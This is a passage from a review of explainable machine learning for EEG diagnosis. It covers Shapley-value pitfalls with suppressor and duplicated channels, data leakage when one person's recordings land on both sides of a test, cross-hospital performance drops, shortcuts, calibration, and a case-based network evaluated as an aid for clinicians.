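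$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over every set of features that leaves out feature $j$, $|S|$ is the number of features in the set, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. With 19 channels there are 262,144 such sets for each channel, so software usually approximates the sum. With two features there are only two sets, and each counts for half:

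$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(1,2) - v(2)\bigr]$$

In the two-channel example, when the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and the classifier outputs 4 − 3 = 1, so $v(1,2) = 1$. Its average output is 0, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The other two values, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$, depend on how the program handles an unknown channel.

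One option is to replace the unknown channel with its average, which is 0. Then $v(1) = 4$ and $v(2) = -3$, and the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 3) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(-3 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 4) = -3$$

Another option is to estimate the output from the channel that is known. Half of channel 1's variance is signal, so (if both parts follow a normal distribution) a reading of 4 suggests a signal of 2. Channel 2 reveals nothing about the signal, so the estimate from it is 0. Now the scores are

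$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2) = -0.5$$

Both pairs add up to the output of 1, as Shapley values must, and both come from the same classifier at the same moment. Channel 2 has a nonzero score in both, but it looks nearly as important as channel 1 in one pair and minor in the other.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows the same effect with a blood test for diabetes. If a patient eats a large breakfast before the test, against the doctor's instructions, the breakfast gets a negative Shapley value, as if it protected against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for high blood sugar. Similarly, strong muscle activity at the temples might get a negative score in a seizure detector because it explains fast activity elsewhere on the scalp. A human reader would discount the fast activity for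 the same reason, so the detector's use of muscle activity would be sensible. But it would be wrong to conclude from the score that people with tense jaws are less likely to have seizures.

They propose a modified score that treats the other features as if someone had set their values, not just observed them. Breakfast then scores 0, and so would channel 2. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which generally can't be worked out from data alone. Nobody has a complete diagram of the sources whose signals reach 19 scalp electrodes. A score of 0 would also hide that the classifier uses channel 2, so this method is better for learning about a disease than for checking a program.

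### How serious is the problem?

Statisticians call a variable like channel 2 a suppressor. It is unrelated to the condition but helps a model remove noise from a variable that is related to it. *Feature salience* (2026) contrasts this with confounding, in which a hidden cause affects both the feature and the label. For example, a hospital that treats sicker patients may also use a noisier amplifier. The noise would then predict illness, so an activation pattern would highlight it. Correcting for suppressors therefore doesn't show a clinician whether a feature reflects the disease.

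Suppressors are probably common in EEG, because all channels recorded against the same reference electrode contain that electrode's activity, and eye movements and heartbeats reach many electrodes at once. But a shared disturbance doesn't always lead to a large weight. If channel 2 also had its own noise with a variance of 1, subtracting channel 2 in full would add as much noise as it removed, and the best weights would be (1, −0.5). In tests on partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, channels without signal were unlikely to receive high weights in most cases.

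The correction also has limits that Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. If the classifier extracts the signal poorly, noise left in its output shows up in the pattern, so a pattern from an inaccurate classifier means little. If two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern for one will highlight the channels of both. Researchers still use the method on brain data, sometimes with precautions. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings but uses only the size of each pattern value, because the sign can depend on arbitrary choices such as how the classes are labelled.

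The original correction works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models by fitting a simple linear model around one prediction and converting its weights into a pattern. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, this produced fewer false positives than other attribution methods.

Developers could also whiten the data before training, which replaces the features with new ones that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines this approach. It is reasonable because weights and patterns agree when the channels are uncorrelated, but each whitened feature is a mixture of the original channels. In the two-channel example, even the version of whitening that keeps each new feature closest to its original channel leaves channel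 2's feature with half the weight of channel 1's.

A simpler remedy is to score each feature on its own. A suppressor then scores 0, but features that matter only in combination can also score 0. If two channels rose and fell together between seizures and moved in opposite directions during them, neither channel alone would reveal a seizure.

### When two features carry the same information

In a random forest, each branch of a decision tree splits the recordings by a threshold on one feature, and that feature's importance score increases by how much the split reduces the impurity of the groups. A common measure of impurity is the chance that two recordings drawn at random from a group belong to different classes. Suppose a tree starts with 50 normal and 50 abnormal recordings, and a threshold on theta power at one electrode sends 40 of the abnormal and 10 of the normal ones to one side and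 the rest to the other. The impurity falls from 0.5 to 0.32, which adds 0.18 to that feature's score. If theta power at a second electrode is nearly the same, splitting by it afterwards hardly reduces the impurity, so its score barely increases.

Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) found what looks like a case of this in *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology*. They trained several classifiers on about 3,000 scalp recordings from Temple University Hospital to separate normal from abnormal ones. In the theta band, the random forest's importance map highlighted T4, an electrode over the right temple, but not T3, its counterpart on the left, even though theta power at the two electrodes correlated at about 0.9.

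The other classifiers gave different results. The team tested what a deep network had learned by randomly changing the signal strength at each frequency and electrode and recording how the predictions changed. More slow activity at either T3 or T4 shifted the network's predictions towards "abnormal". A third method, which classifies recordings by how strongly the channels vary together, also produced a map that highlighted both sides. Gemein and colleagues concluded that the forest's map was misleading and that readable features have limits as a way to interpret a classifier.

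Slow activity over one temple can point to a lesion on that side, whereas slowing on both sides suggests a more widespread problem. A clinician who took the forest's map at face value could therefore look for a lesion in the right temporal lobe that isn't there. The map may be accurate about the forest, which probably did use T4 more than T3. But the two features are so similar that retraining the forest on slightly different patients could easily change which one it favors. The map is also an average over all the recordings, so it would not show which side was slow in any one patient.

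Versions of SHAP differ in how they score duplicated features. Suppose the values at T3 and T4 were always identical, and a model simply output the value at T4. When both values are 2 above average, a version that replaces unknown features with their averages gives T4 a score of 2 and T3 a score of 0, which matches the model's calculation. A version that estimates the output from the known features gives each a score of 1, because T3 is as informative as T4, even though the model never uses T3.

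The version that uses averages isn't always better. It depends on the model's output for high theta at T4 and ordinary theta at T3, a combination that rarely occurs in real recordings. A complex model's output for such inputs may be close to arbitrary.

### Do different models produce the same map?

A clinician would have more reason to trust an importance map if several models trained on different data produced the same one. Chybowski, Abdullateef and colleagues (2025) collected much of the material for such a test in *PySeizure*. They trained seven seizure detectors on recordings from children in Boston and on the Temple University Hospital seizure collection, then tested each detector on both datasets. Three detectors used up to about 40 types of handcrafted feature, and four used the voltages directly.

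SHAP ranked power and energy in several frequency bands highly, along with coastline (line length), zero crossings and some connectivity measures. For the models that used voltages, the frontal-central and temporal channels mattered most. These results are plausible, but the main charts combine several models. If one model relied on the left temple and another on the right, the combined chart would show both and match neither model. The team also plots each model separately, but does not score how closely the plots agree.

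The program's default selection step keeps every feature that seems relevant, including those that largely duplicate each other. For example, line length and signal energy both rise when the EEG waves get taller, so their order in the importance ranking may not mean much.

Some of the charts explain models that barely worked. When a model trained on one dataset analysed the other, its area under the curve was typically between 0.5 and 0.7, and one model scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. SHAP can still show accurately what such a model relied on. That would help explain why it failed, but it is poor evidence about which features indicate a seizure.

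*Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning* (Ranasingha, Haputhanthri et al., 2025) compares importance maps with clinical records. Its network is designed to predict seizures in newborns up to 30 minutes ahead from EEG and heart recordings. For each of nine babies, the researchers took three five-second segments from before a seizure and scored each channel by dividing the mean of its SHAP values by their standard deviation. They set negative scores to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1.

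For most of the babies, the team reports partial agreement between the high-scoring channels and the recorded seizure region. This agreement is hard to evaluate because they used only nine electrodes and counted channels near the region as well as those inside it. They also don't estimate how often a random map would have agreed equally well. Rescaling gives the top channel a score of 1 even when all the SHAP values are tiny, so a weak map can look as decisive as a strong one.

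The team suggests that mismatches may reflect early spread of the seizure or differences between babies. Those explanations are reasonable, but they make it difficult for any map to count as evidence against the model. The model that produced the maps had trained on other segments from the same babies. Since the non-seizure segments came from at least an hour before a seizure, the model could have learned anything that changes slowly during a recording, such as sleep or a drying electrode. When the team tested the network on babies it had not trained on, it was right only 58.5% of the time. Ranasingha and colleagues say experts still need to validate the maps.

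### Scoring sources instead of channels

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, offer a way to keep the explanation faithful without giving a high score to a channel that contains only noise. They start from integrated gradients, an attribution method that moves gradually from a baseline input, such as a flat trace, to the real one and adds up each input's effect along the way:

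$$\text{score}_j = (x_j - b_j) \cdot \bar{g}_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of input $j$ in the recording and $b_j$ is its baseline value. The slope $\bar{g}_j$ is the change in the model's output per unit change in that input, averaged along a straight line from the baseline to the recording. The scores add up to the model's output for the recording minus its output for the baseline. For the two-channel classifier, the scores are 4 and −3, the same as SHAP with averages.

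Their method first rewrites the recording in terms of other quantities, then scores those. The model doesn't change, because the program can convert the quantities back into voltages before passing them to it. If the method rewrites the two channels as the signal $s$ and the disturbance $d$, the classifier's output is $1 \cdot s + 0 \cdot d$. When $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the signal scores 1 and the disturbance scores 0. The disturbance no longer looks important, and the scores still describe exactly what the classifier computed.

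In a real recording nobody knows the sources, so the program has to estimate them. Kechris and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals that add up to the recorded channels. They tried this with a seizure detector and a 19-channel scalp recording. One component contained most of the seizure, a spike-and-wave rhythm at about 4.5 Hz, and it got by far the highest score. The components with mostly muscle activity scored close to zero. A neurologist could check this much more easily than 19 channel scores, because each component is a trace that looks like either a seizure or an artefact.

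They also tested whether the scores matched the detector's behaviour. When they kept only the top-scoring component, the seizure probability changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.44 when they kept a random one. Removing the top component changed it by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for a random one. The scores clearly identify something the detector uses. But many of the 19 components may be irrelevant to the detector, so beating a random choice is a fairly easy test, and picking the component with the largest waves might have done nearly as well. Removing the top component had only a modest effect, which suggests that the detector could often find the seizure in the other components.

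ICA shows how strongly each component appears at each electrode, which gives only a rough idea of where in the brain it comes from. A more precise estimate requires a model of the head, as in EEG-PRISM. ICA may also separate seizures badly once they spread, because activity in two areas that drive each other is no longer independent. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice of transformation can produce maps that look clean but are misleading.

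## Do models built on readable features perform as well, and do they hold up in new patients?

Even if clinicians can follow every step of a classifier's calculation, they have little to act on if its answers are often wrong. Developers disagree about how much readable features reduce accuracy. Sahota and colleagues report that such features can match deep networks, while Qamar and colleagues argue that they limit how well a detector performs on new data. The dispute is hard to settle because many published accuracies come from tests that used data from the same people for both training and testing.

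### Comparisons on the same recordings

Poggi (2026), in *Automated Detection of Abnormal Pediatric Electroencephalograms Using Machine Learning*, compared two ways of telling normal from abnormal EEGs in children at the University Hospital in Essen. The first was gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the second was a deep network that classified images made from the raw signal. The network detected 78.3% of abnormal EEGs and correctly identified 89.6% of normal ones, compared with 65.2% and 93% for gradient boosting.

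These percentages fit a test set of 69 abnormal and 115 normal recordings. If that was its size, the network found 54 abnormal recordings and wrongly flagged 12 normal ones, while gradient boosting found 45 and wrongly flagged 8. The choice of cut-offs may explain some of the gap. A lower cut-off would let gradient boosting find more abnormal recordings but with more false alarms, and one pair of figures per model isn't enough to tell whether it would match the network.

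Sahota and colleagues compared KnowEEG, their random forest, with five deep models on five tasks, two of which used hospital recordings. KnowEEG matched or beat the deep models. Four of the deep models first learned from unlabelled EEG, as foundation models do, but only from the task's own data, so the comparison hardly tests what a foundation model gains from training on large collections of other recordings.

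Chybowski and colleagues split their data by patient and found that the better type of detector depended on the dataset. On the Boston recordings, the best feature-based detector had an area under the curve of 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the best detector that used voltages directly. On the Temple recordings, the best voltage-based detector reached 0.86 and the best feature-based one 0.76. The best feature-based detector in Boston was a small neural network, so a clinician could read its inputs but not follow its calculation. Logistic regression, whose weighted sum a clinician could follow, reached 0.87 in Boston and 0.71 at Temple.

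### One person on both sides of the test

Researchers usually cut each recording into short pieces and treat each piece as a separate example. If they then assign the pieces to the training and test sets at random, most people end up in both. Pieces from one person resemble each other because the skull, electrode contacts and resting rhythm stay much the same. Through this form of data leakage, a classifier can learn to identify a person and repeat their diagnosis from the training set.

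Suppose someone randomly shuffled the diagnoses of 28 people. A classifier that could identify each person from their EEG would still label nearly every test segment correctly if its training data included other segments from the same people. On new people, it would be right about half the time.

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when data from the same people are used to both train and test deep networks. According to *Configurable Modular EEG Classification Framework with Multiscale Features and Ensemble Learning* (Han, Emara and colleagues, 2026), that study found that accuracy fell from 99.8% to 53% when the training and test sets contained different people, and that only 27% of the reviewed studies adequately avoided this overlap.

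Han and colleagues found a large drop in performance with readable features. They computed amplitude statistics, band power, wavelet coefficients and fractal dimension, and had seven standard classifiers vote on whether each EEG segment came from a person with schizophrenia. Aggul (2026), in *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, ran a similar test with a random forest on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, used the same ADHD recordings to compare band-power models with deep networks.

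| Source | People | Model | Pieces split at random | Whole people held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 28, schizophrenia or healthy | Seven classifiers on features | 98.06% | 76.12% |
| Han and colleagues | 84 adolescents, schizophrenia symptoms or healthy | Seven classifiers on features | 91.47% | 70.71% |
| Aggul | 121 children, ADHD or control | Random forest on features | 95.59%* | 60.98%* |
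| Aggul | 149 adults, Parkinson's or control | Random forest on features | 92.02%* | 56.17%* |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | The same 121 children | Support vector machine on band power | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Geethapriya and Pattabiraman | The same 121 children | Convolutional network on voltages | 75.2% | 72.7% |

All figures are for single pieces. An asterisk marks balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 50%.

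Han and colleagues report more pieces in the test set for the first random split (7,206) than in the whole dataset (7,191), but the drop in accuracy on the stricter test is much too large to depend on that error. A shortage of training data can't explain the drop either, because they trained on everyone except one person for the stricter test and on only half the pieces for the random split. Combining the pieces from each person raised accuracy to 82.14% (23 of 28 people) and 77.38% (65 of 84). With only 28 people, the plausible range for the first figure is about 68% to 96%.

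Aggul rescaled each channel using each person's own mean and standard deviation, so the forest could not use overall wave size to identify people. The leak persisted, presumably because the balance between frequency bands also differs from person to person. Neighbouring windows also overlapped by half, so a test window could share a second of signal with a training window.

The ordinary accuracy for Parkinson's disease on unseen people was 68%, higher than the balanced figure. But two thirds of the participants had the disease, so always answering "Parkinson's" would have been right for 67% of them.

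In Geethapriya and Pattabiraman's study, the band-power model and the convolutional network both had an area under the curve of 0.72 on unseen children. The network was more accurate at the default cut-off, where it correctly classified 88% of ADHD pieces but only 53% of control pieces, compared with 68% and 63% for the band-power model. The study concludes that band-power features are highly vulnerable to leakage and that convolutional networks carry over better to new people. The band-power model did gain more from the random split, but that gain measures how misleading the split was, not how well the model works on a new child. Brookshire and colleagues' result also shows that leakage can affect deep networks.

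Aggul's deep networks reached a balanced accuracy of 73% for ADHD and 64% for Parkinson's disease on unseen people. These scores are much higher than the forest's but aren't directly comparable, because Aggul calculated them per person, after averaging many windows, and the forest's were calculated per window. The ADHD score also had a wide plausible range, 66% to 80%, despite the dataset's 15,014 windows, because dividing a recording into more windows doesn't add more people.

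Some readable models do well even on new people. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 93.5% under repeated tests on held-out participants. The paper also warns that the dataset reuses participant numbers across diagnostic folders, so a program that splits by number alone can treat two people as one. A result this high should be tested on recordings from elsewhere, because holding people out removes only the clues specific to a person. If a clinic recorded all its patients with one amplifier and all its healthy volunteers with another, a model could still use that difference to classify new participants.

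### Recordings from another hospital

Sun and colleagues report that their detector was 98.73% accurate in distinguishing scalp recordings of healthy people from seizures recorded inside patients' skulls. It uses five features: spike energy, sharp-wave energy, permutation entropy, fractal dimension and a measure of how quickly the other four change. When they trained it on this dataset, from Bonn, Germany, and tested it on scalp recordings from New Delhi, accuracy fell to 82.17%. Training on the New Delhi data and testing on the Bonn data gave 77.17%. Training and testing within a single dataset gave 97.87% and 98.25%.

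If the team tested on the whole Bonn dataset, the 77.17% is lower than the 80% a program would have scored by always answering "no seizure", because four fifths of the recordings are non-seizure. The high scores within each dataset are also a doubtful guide to performance in new patients. The New Delhi data contain 50 files for each phase from only ten patients, and Sun and colleagues split by recording, not by person, so the same patient's recordings could appear in both the training and test data.

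The detectors in Chybowski and colleagues' study lost even more. The best feature-based detector and the best voltage-based one both scored 0.62 when trained on the Boston recordings and tested on the Temple ones. When trained on Temple and tested on Boston, the feature-based detector led by 0.67 to 0.62, but its scores varied by about 0.15 between repetitions, so the lead means little. Readable features made no clear difference to how well the detectors coped with the change of hospital. For the combined vote of the seven models trained on Temple and tested on Boston, the abstract gives 0.762, but the results table gives 0.644.

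*Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol* (Rehman and Mun, 2026) describes models built on 27 readable features per channel. In six Boston patients, each tested with a model trained on the other five, the area under the curve was 0.998. On recordings of 12 adults from Siena, Italy, the better models had an area under the curve between 0.83 and 0.86.

It isn't clear how much of this drop comes from moving the model to a new dataset. Rehman and Mun say they applied the trained classifiers to the Siena data, but they also describe a test that leaves out one Siena patient at a time, which would mean retraining on Siena data. Either way, the promise of zero false alarms did not hold in Siena. The model that found the most seizures there, 35 of 37, had a specificity of 83%. If that figure refers to five-second windows, the model wrongly flagged about one seizure-free window in six.

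Results are similar for detecting the brief discharges between seizures. In *Epilepsy-IEDs*, Ao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a gradient boosting model on 141 scalp recordings. Its area under the curve was 0.966 in the main evaluation and between 0.878 and 0.890 in held-out epilepsy patients. Its specificity was only 71.54% in a group without epilepsy, which matters for diagnosis, where Alcala‐Zermeno and colleagues consider over-reading the more damaging error.

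### Can a reader spot a shortcut?

A shortcut is something that correlates with the diagnosis in a particular dataset but isn't part of the disease, such as age, a drug, muscle activity or the recording equipment. Readable features should make shortcuts easier to notice, because a clinician can ask what else would raise "beta power" but not what else would raise an unnamed number inside a network. In practice, teams have often seen signs of a shortcut and interpreted them as support for their model.

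In the Bonn dataset, for example, Sun and colleagues ranked their features with SHAP, and the energy of spikes and sharp waves came first, which they consider consistent with how clinicians diagnose epilepsy. But voltages are larger inside the skull, which could produce the same ranking. A reader could recognise this problem from the feature list only if they also knew where the electrodes were. Electrode location probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy, which was still 97.47% when both classes were recorded inside the skull.

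*Clinically Calibrated Machine Learning Benchmarks for Large-Scale Multi-Disorder EEG Classification* (Samanta, Mewada and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers for eleven groups of disorders, trained on 553 recordings from 191 patients at one hospital. Accuracy was 80.2% for seizure disorders but 99.1% for disorders of the peripheral nerves, which lie outside the brain and spinal cord. It would be surprising if scalp EEG really identified nerve disease better than epilepsy.

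The leading features for nerve disorders included how often the voltage crosses zero and the share of fast gamma activity, both of which muscle activity can raise. Samanta and colleagues mention muscle activity, but they take the features' match with known physiology as a sign that the model did not rely on quirks of the dataset. A clinician could just as reasonably suspect that the model detects tense muscles, whatever their cause.

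Leakage is another possible explanation. The paper describes a split by patient, but its results for all eleven disorders fit test sets containing almost exactly a fifth of the recordings with that disorder, such as 68 of 340 for seizures and 7 of 34 for nerve disorders. A random split of recordings would produce these numbers, while a split by patient would do so only with careful balancing. If recordings from one patient were in both the training and test sets, the model could have recognised the patient, and a list of features would not reveal this.

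Models with long feature lists are also hard to check. Samanta and colleagues computed 3,108 features per recording, and the ten most important for seizures account for less than 6% of the total importance, assuming the scores add up to 1, as they usually do. A clinician who found nothing suspicious in those ten would still have checked very little of the model.

Han and colleagues interpret a feature in a way that conflicts with their own background section. Their schizophrenia classifier relied partly on raised entropy, which they say agrees with earlier findings of reduced complexity in the disease, but raised entropy normally means a more irregular signal. Muscle activity is one possible explanation for the raised entropy that would be worth testing. An advantage of readable features is that an outsider can notice this contradiction from the feature's name and direction alone.

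Rehman and Mun came closest to finding a shortcut by reading features. In the Boston data, the leading features included the spread of the voltages. The Siena data were dominated by skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of voltages is. Skewness at one left temporal electrode was among the top features in 53 of 60 combinations of model and patient. Rehman and Mun suggest that the change reflects the wiring, because the Boston channels record the difference between two neighbouring electrodes, while the Siena channels compare each electrode with a common reference. They recommend features that depend less on the wiring, such as relative band power.

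This shows how readable features can help a team form a theory about why a model behaves differently at another hospital. However, the researchers looked for the cause only after accuracy had dropped, and they did not test the theory by rewiring the channels in software. None of these teams found a shortcut by reading a feature list, removed it and showed that the model improved. They also did not compare how easily a reader would notice the same shortcut in a deep network.

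Testing directly for a suspected shortcut is more reliable. Ao and colleagues worried that sleep might influence their discharge detector, so they repeated the analysis with only daytime recordings. The area under the curve was 0.973, compared with 0.966 for all recordings, so the detector did not need sleep to do well. This check works equally well for a deep network, because it requires a list of likely confounders and suitable recordings but no readable features.

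### Rare conditions and cut-offs

Even a classifier that holds up in new patients can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the condition is rare. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really have the condition:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who have the condition. Suppose the two Essen models screened 1,000 recordings, of which 50 were abnormal. The deep network would find 39 of the 50 and wrongly flag 99 normal recordings, for a positive predictive value of 28%. Gradient boosting would find 33 and wrongly flag 67, for a value of 33%. The network would find six more abnormal recordings but raise 32 more false alarms.

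*Pediatric Clarity* describes a commercial algorithm that looks for status epilepticus in critically ill children. When it gave no alarm, it was right 99.8% of the time, but only 28.3% of its alarms were correct. Of the 43 false alarms, 12 came from short seizures and 16 from highly epileptiform patterns, and only eight children had normal recordings. An explanation that distinguished these groups would help a doctor decide how urgently to respond.

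Developers often lower a classifier's cut-off to catch more rare cases. Samanta and colleagues did this for developmental delay, which applied to 31 of their 553 recordings. Lowering the cut-off from the default to 0.03 raised the sensitivity, the share of positive test recordings the classifier found, from 33.3% to 83.3%. These figures fit a rise from two to five out of six recordings. With so few cases, the true sensitivity at the lower cut-off could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. About half of the ten recordings flagged at that cut-off would have been false alarms.

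The classifier performed worse for cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke. The results are consistent with a test set containing 11 positive recordings, of which the classifier found nine while wrongly flagging 32 others. On those counts, nearly four in five alarms were false, which a clinician needs to know even if they understand the cut-off of 0.18.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss every example of a rare class. In *From Annotation to Prediction*, Alharbi, Aldayel and colleagues (2026) classified one-second segments of EEG from 28 people as normal, slowing, epileptiform discharges or seizure, and kept training and test patients separate. A support vector machine was right 90% of the time and a random forest 89%, but neither detected any epileptiform discharges. The team attributes this to the small number of examples, 372 segments compared with 5,957 normal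 ones.

The features may also be responsible, because Alharbi and colleagues averaged each one over all 23 channels, and a brief discharge at a few electrodes would hardly change that average. A clinician who knew the formula could predict this failure without running the model, which makes readable features useful here.

Clinicians also need accurate probabilities. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, about 20% of the cases to which it gives a 20% probability turn out to have the condition. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities would not change its area under the curve, which measures only how well it ranks cases, but about 40% of the cases now given a 20% probability would have the condition. Rehman and Mun corrected each model's probabilities using a held-out fifth of the training data, then checked them on the left-out patient. XGBoost's probabilities were close to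 the observed rates, while the random forest, which used the same readable features, was too confident when it gave high probabilities.

Calibration can fail when a model is used at a hospital where the condition is more or less common or the equipment differs. Rehman and Mun recommend setting aside 10% to 20% of a new hospital's recordings to readjust the probabilities, and suggest lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to between 0.3 and 0.4 to recover missed seizures. For a rare disorder, that sample might contain only a few positive cases. For example, if 5% of a hospital's 200 recordings are positive, the 20 to 40 set aside would be expected to include only one or two positive cases.

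## Do clinicians decide better when a model shows its reasons?

A classifier that stays accurate at a new hospital is still useful only if clinicians make better decisions with it. Clinicians generally do better when they see an accurate model's predictions. Developers often argue that clinicians will use a model more wisely if they can also see its reasons, but it is much less clear that this improves their decisions further, and EEG researchers have barely tested it.

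### Classifying by likeness

Case-based networks learn their own features but explain each output by showing similar recordings. They compare a new EEG sample with reference cases, which are real, stored samples, and label it according to the ones it most resembles.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an interpretable network, ProtoPMed-EEG, that sorts 50-second EEG samples from intensive care patients into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". The four patterns are periodic discharges (sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals) and rhythmic slow waves, each occurring either mainly on one side of the head or on both. The team used 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients and kept the training and test patients separate.

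A feature extractor first turns the voltages into numbers. The team made it by removing the last layer of an earlier black-box network, SPaRCNet, and training the rest further. It produces 255 numbers for every ten seconds of EEG, so a 50-second sample becomes a list of 1,275 numbers.

The program then compares this list with the lists for 45 reference cases. It treats each list as an arrow in a space of 1,275 dimensions and measures the angle $\theta$ between two arrows:

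$$s = 64\cos\theta = 64\,\frac{f(x)\cdot p}{\|f(x)\|\,\|p\|}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list for the new sample and $p$ is the list for a reference case. The similarity $s$ is 64 if the two lists, drawn as arrows, point the same way, and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, so their similarity is 61.4.

During training, the program moves the reference arrows to improve accuracy, and at intervals it replaces each one with the arrow of the nearest real sample. The replacements come only from 10,641 samples on which at least 20 experts had voted. The program can therefore show a clinician an actual recording for each reference case.

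Finally, every reference case adds to or subtracts from the score of each class $c$:

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_{j=1}^{45} s_j\,w_{jc}$$

The weight $w_{jc}$ connects reference case $j$ to class $c$. A seizure case starts with a weight of 1 for "seizure" and −1 for the other five classes, and training adjusts these weights. A standard formula turns the six class scores into probabilities.

Thirty of the reference cases each belong to one class, with five cases per class. The other 15 each lie between two classes, one for every possible pair, because many patterns in intensive care are intermediate. For example, periodic discharges that occur twice a second are more harmful than those that occur once a second, and the faster ones tend to match a case between periodic discharges and seizure. Barnett and colleagues suggest that such a match could help a doctor decide how aggressively to treat.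 That would be an advantage over a label alone, but their study did not test it.

In an example from the program's screen, the three nearest reference cases have similarities of 0.911, 0.900 and 0.760, where 1 means identical, and weights of 0.430, 0.371 and 0.548. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 0.392, 0.334 and 0.417. The least similar case contributes the most because its weight is the largest. A clinician who judged only by how alike the traces looked would get the order of contributions wrong, but anyone can check the order because the screen shows all the numbers.

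### A faithful explanation of an unreadable likeness

This explanation is faithful because the program calculates the label from the similarities and weights. If the screen shows that a sample resembles a periodic-discharge case, the program used that resemblance to produce the label.

However, the program computes the resemblance from 1,275 numbers that nobody can interpret. If a new sample and a reference case have discharges at the same rate, similar voltages and the same kind of muscle artefact, the screen shows a high similarity, but a clinician can't tell which of the three produced it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the final steps are interpretable, and that clinicians must infer how much weight the model gives to properties such as amplitude. The feature extractor also started out as part of SPaRCNet, a black-box network, so any shortcut SPaRCNet had learned could survive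 in the new model.

Barnett and colleagues partly checked whether recordings that the network places close together are alike. For each test sample, they found the ten nearest test samples and counted how many belonged to the same class. On average 71% did, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures the figure was only 31%, compared with 23%. So about seven of the ten recordings that the network places closest to a seizure are not seizures according to the experts' majority vote. Some of this is unavoidable, because seizures are rare in the data and experts often disagree about them. Still, "this looks like that" comparisons are least dependable for seizures, which doctors most need to recognise.

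The explanation on the screen also leaves out 42 of the 45 terms in the sum, and those terms can change the result.

Building in the explanation did not make the network less accurate. Its average area under the curve was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet. Barnett and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but that depends on treating samples from one patient as independent. When they resampled whole patients instead, their network had the higher area under the curve in only 77% of the resamples. The new network also uses 50 seconds of EEG, while SPaRCNet is designed to use ten, so the extra context may account for some of the gain. The new network's area under the curve was 0.85 on recordings from a second Boston hospital.

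### Eight users, 100 samples

Barnett and colleagues also tested whether the network helps people who are not EEG experts. They invited 13 clinical staff, and eight, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from neurology, stroke medicine and dermatology, finished the study. Each person classified the same 100 samples with and without the network's help, two weeks apart. Three people, chosen at random, had the network's help first. The six classes were equally common, and the team chose samples on which experts largely agreed.

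Users' average accuracy rose from 47% without the model's help to 71% with it. According to the preprint by Barnett and colleagues, everyone improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. The five people who started without help gained 27 points on average, and the three who started with it gained 20. Practice alone can't explain the improvement, because it would have made those who started with help do worse with it than without. Users recognised 45% of the seizures without help and 65% with it. Even with help, they missed about a third of the seizures in samples that experts found fairly clear.

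The average time per sample rose from 25 to 32 seconds, but the difference may not mean much because times varied widely (the standard deviations were 39 and 33 seconds).

Users also agreed with each other more when they had help, with κ rising from 0.35 to 0.54. But people who follow the same advice will agree more often even when it is wrong, so this adds little to the accuracy result.

The study can't show that the reasons helped, because no group saw the predictions without them. The screen showed a bar chart of the network's six probabilities next to one reference case. A user could have ignored the reference case, picked the tallest bar every time and improved just as much.

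The paper does not report how many of the 100 samples the network classified correctly, so readers can't compare the users with the network alone. If the network got 85 right, users would have done better to copy it, and the reference cases may even have led them away from correct answers. If it got 65 right, the users added something of their own. These two results would lead a hospital to opposite conclusions about how to use the network.

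The study's screen also left out the similarities and weights, so users could not follow the network's reasoning. In effect, the study tested a label accompanied by an example. In the survey afterwards, one user said the probabilities were useful. Another criticized the examples, which were meant to explain the prediction, and wrote, "The AI seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg."

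### Finding similar discharges

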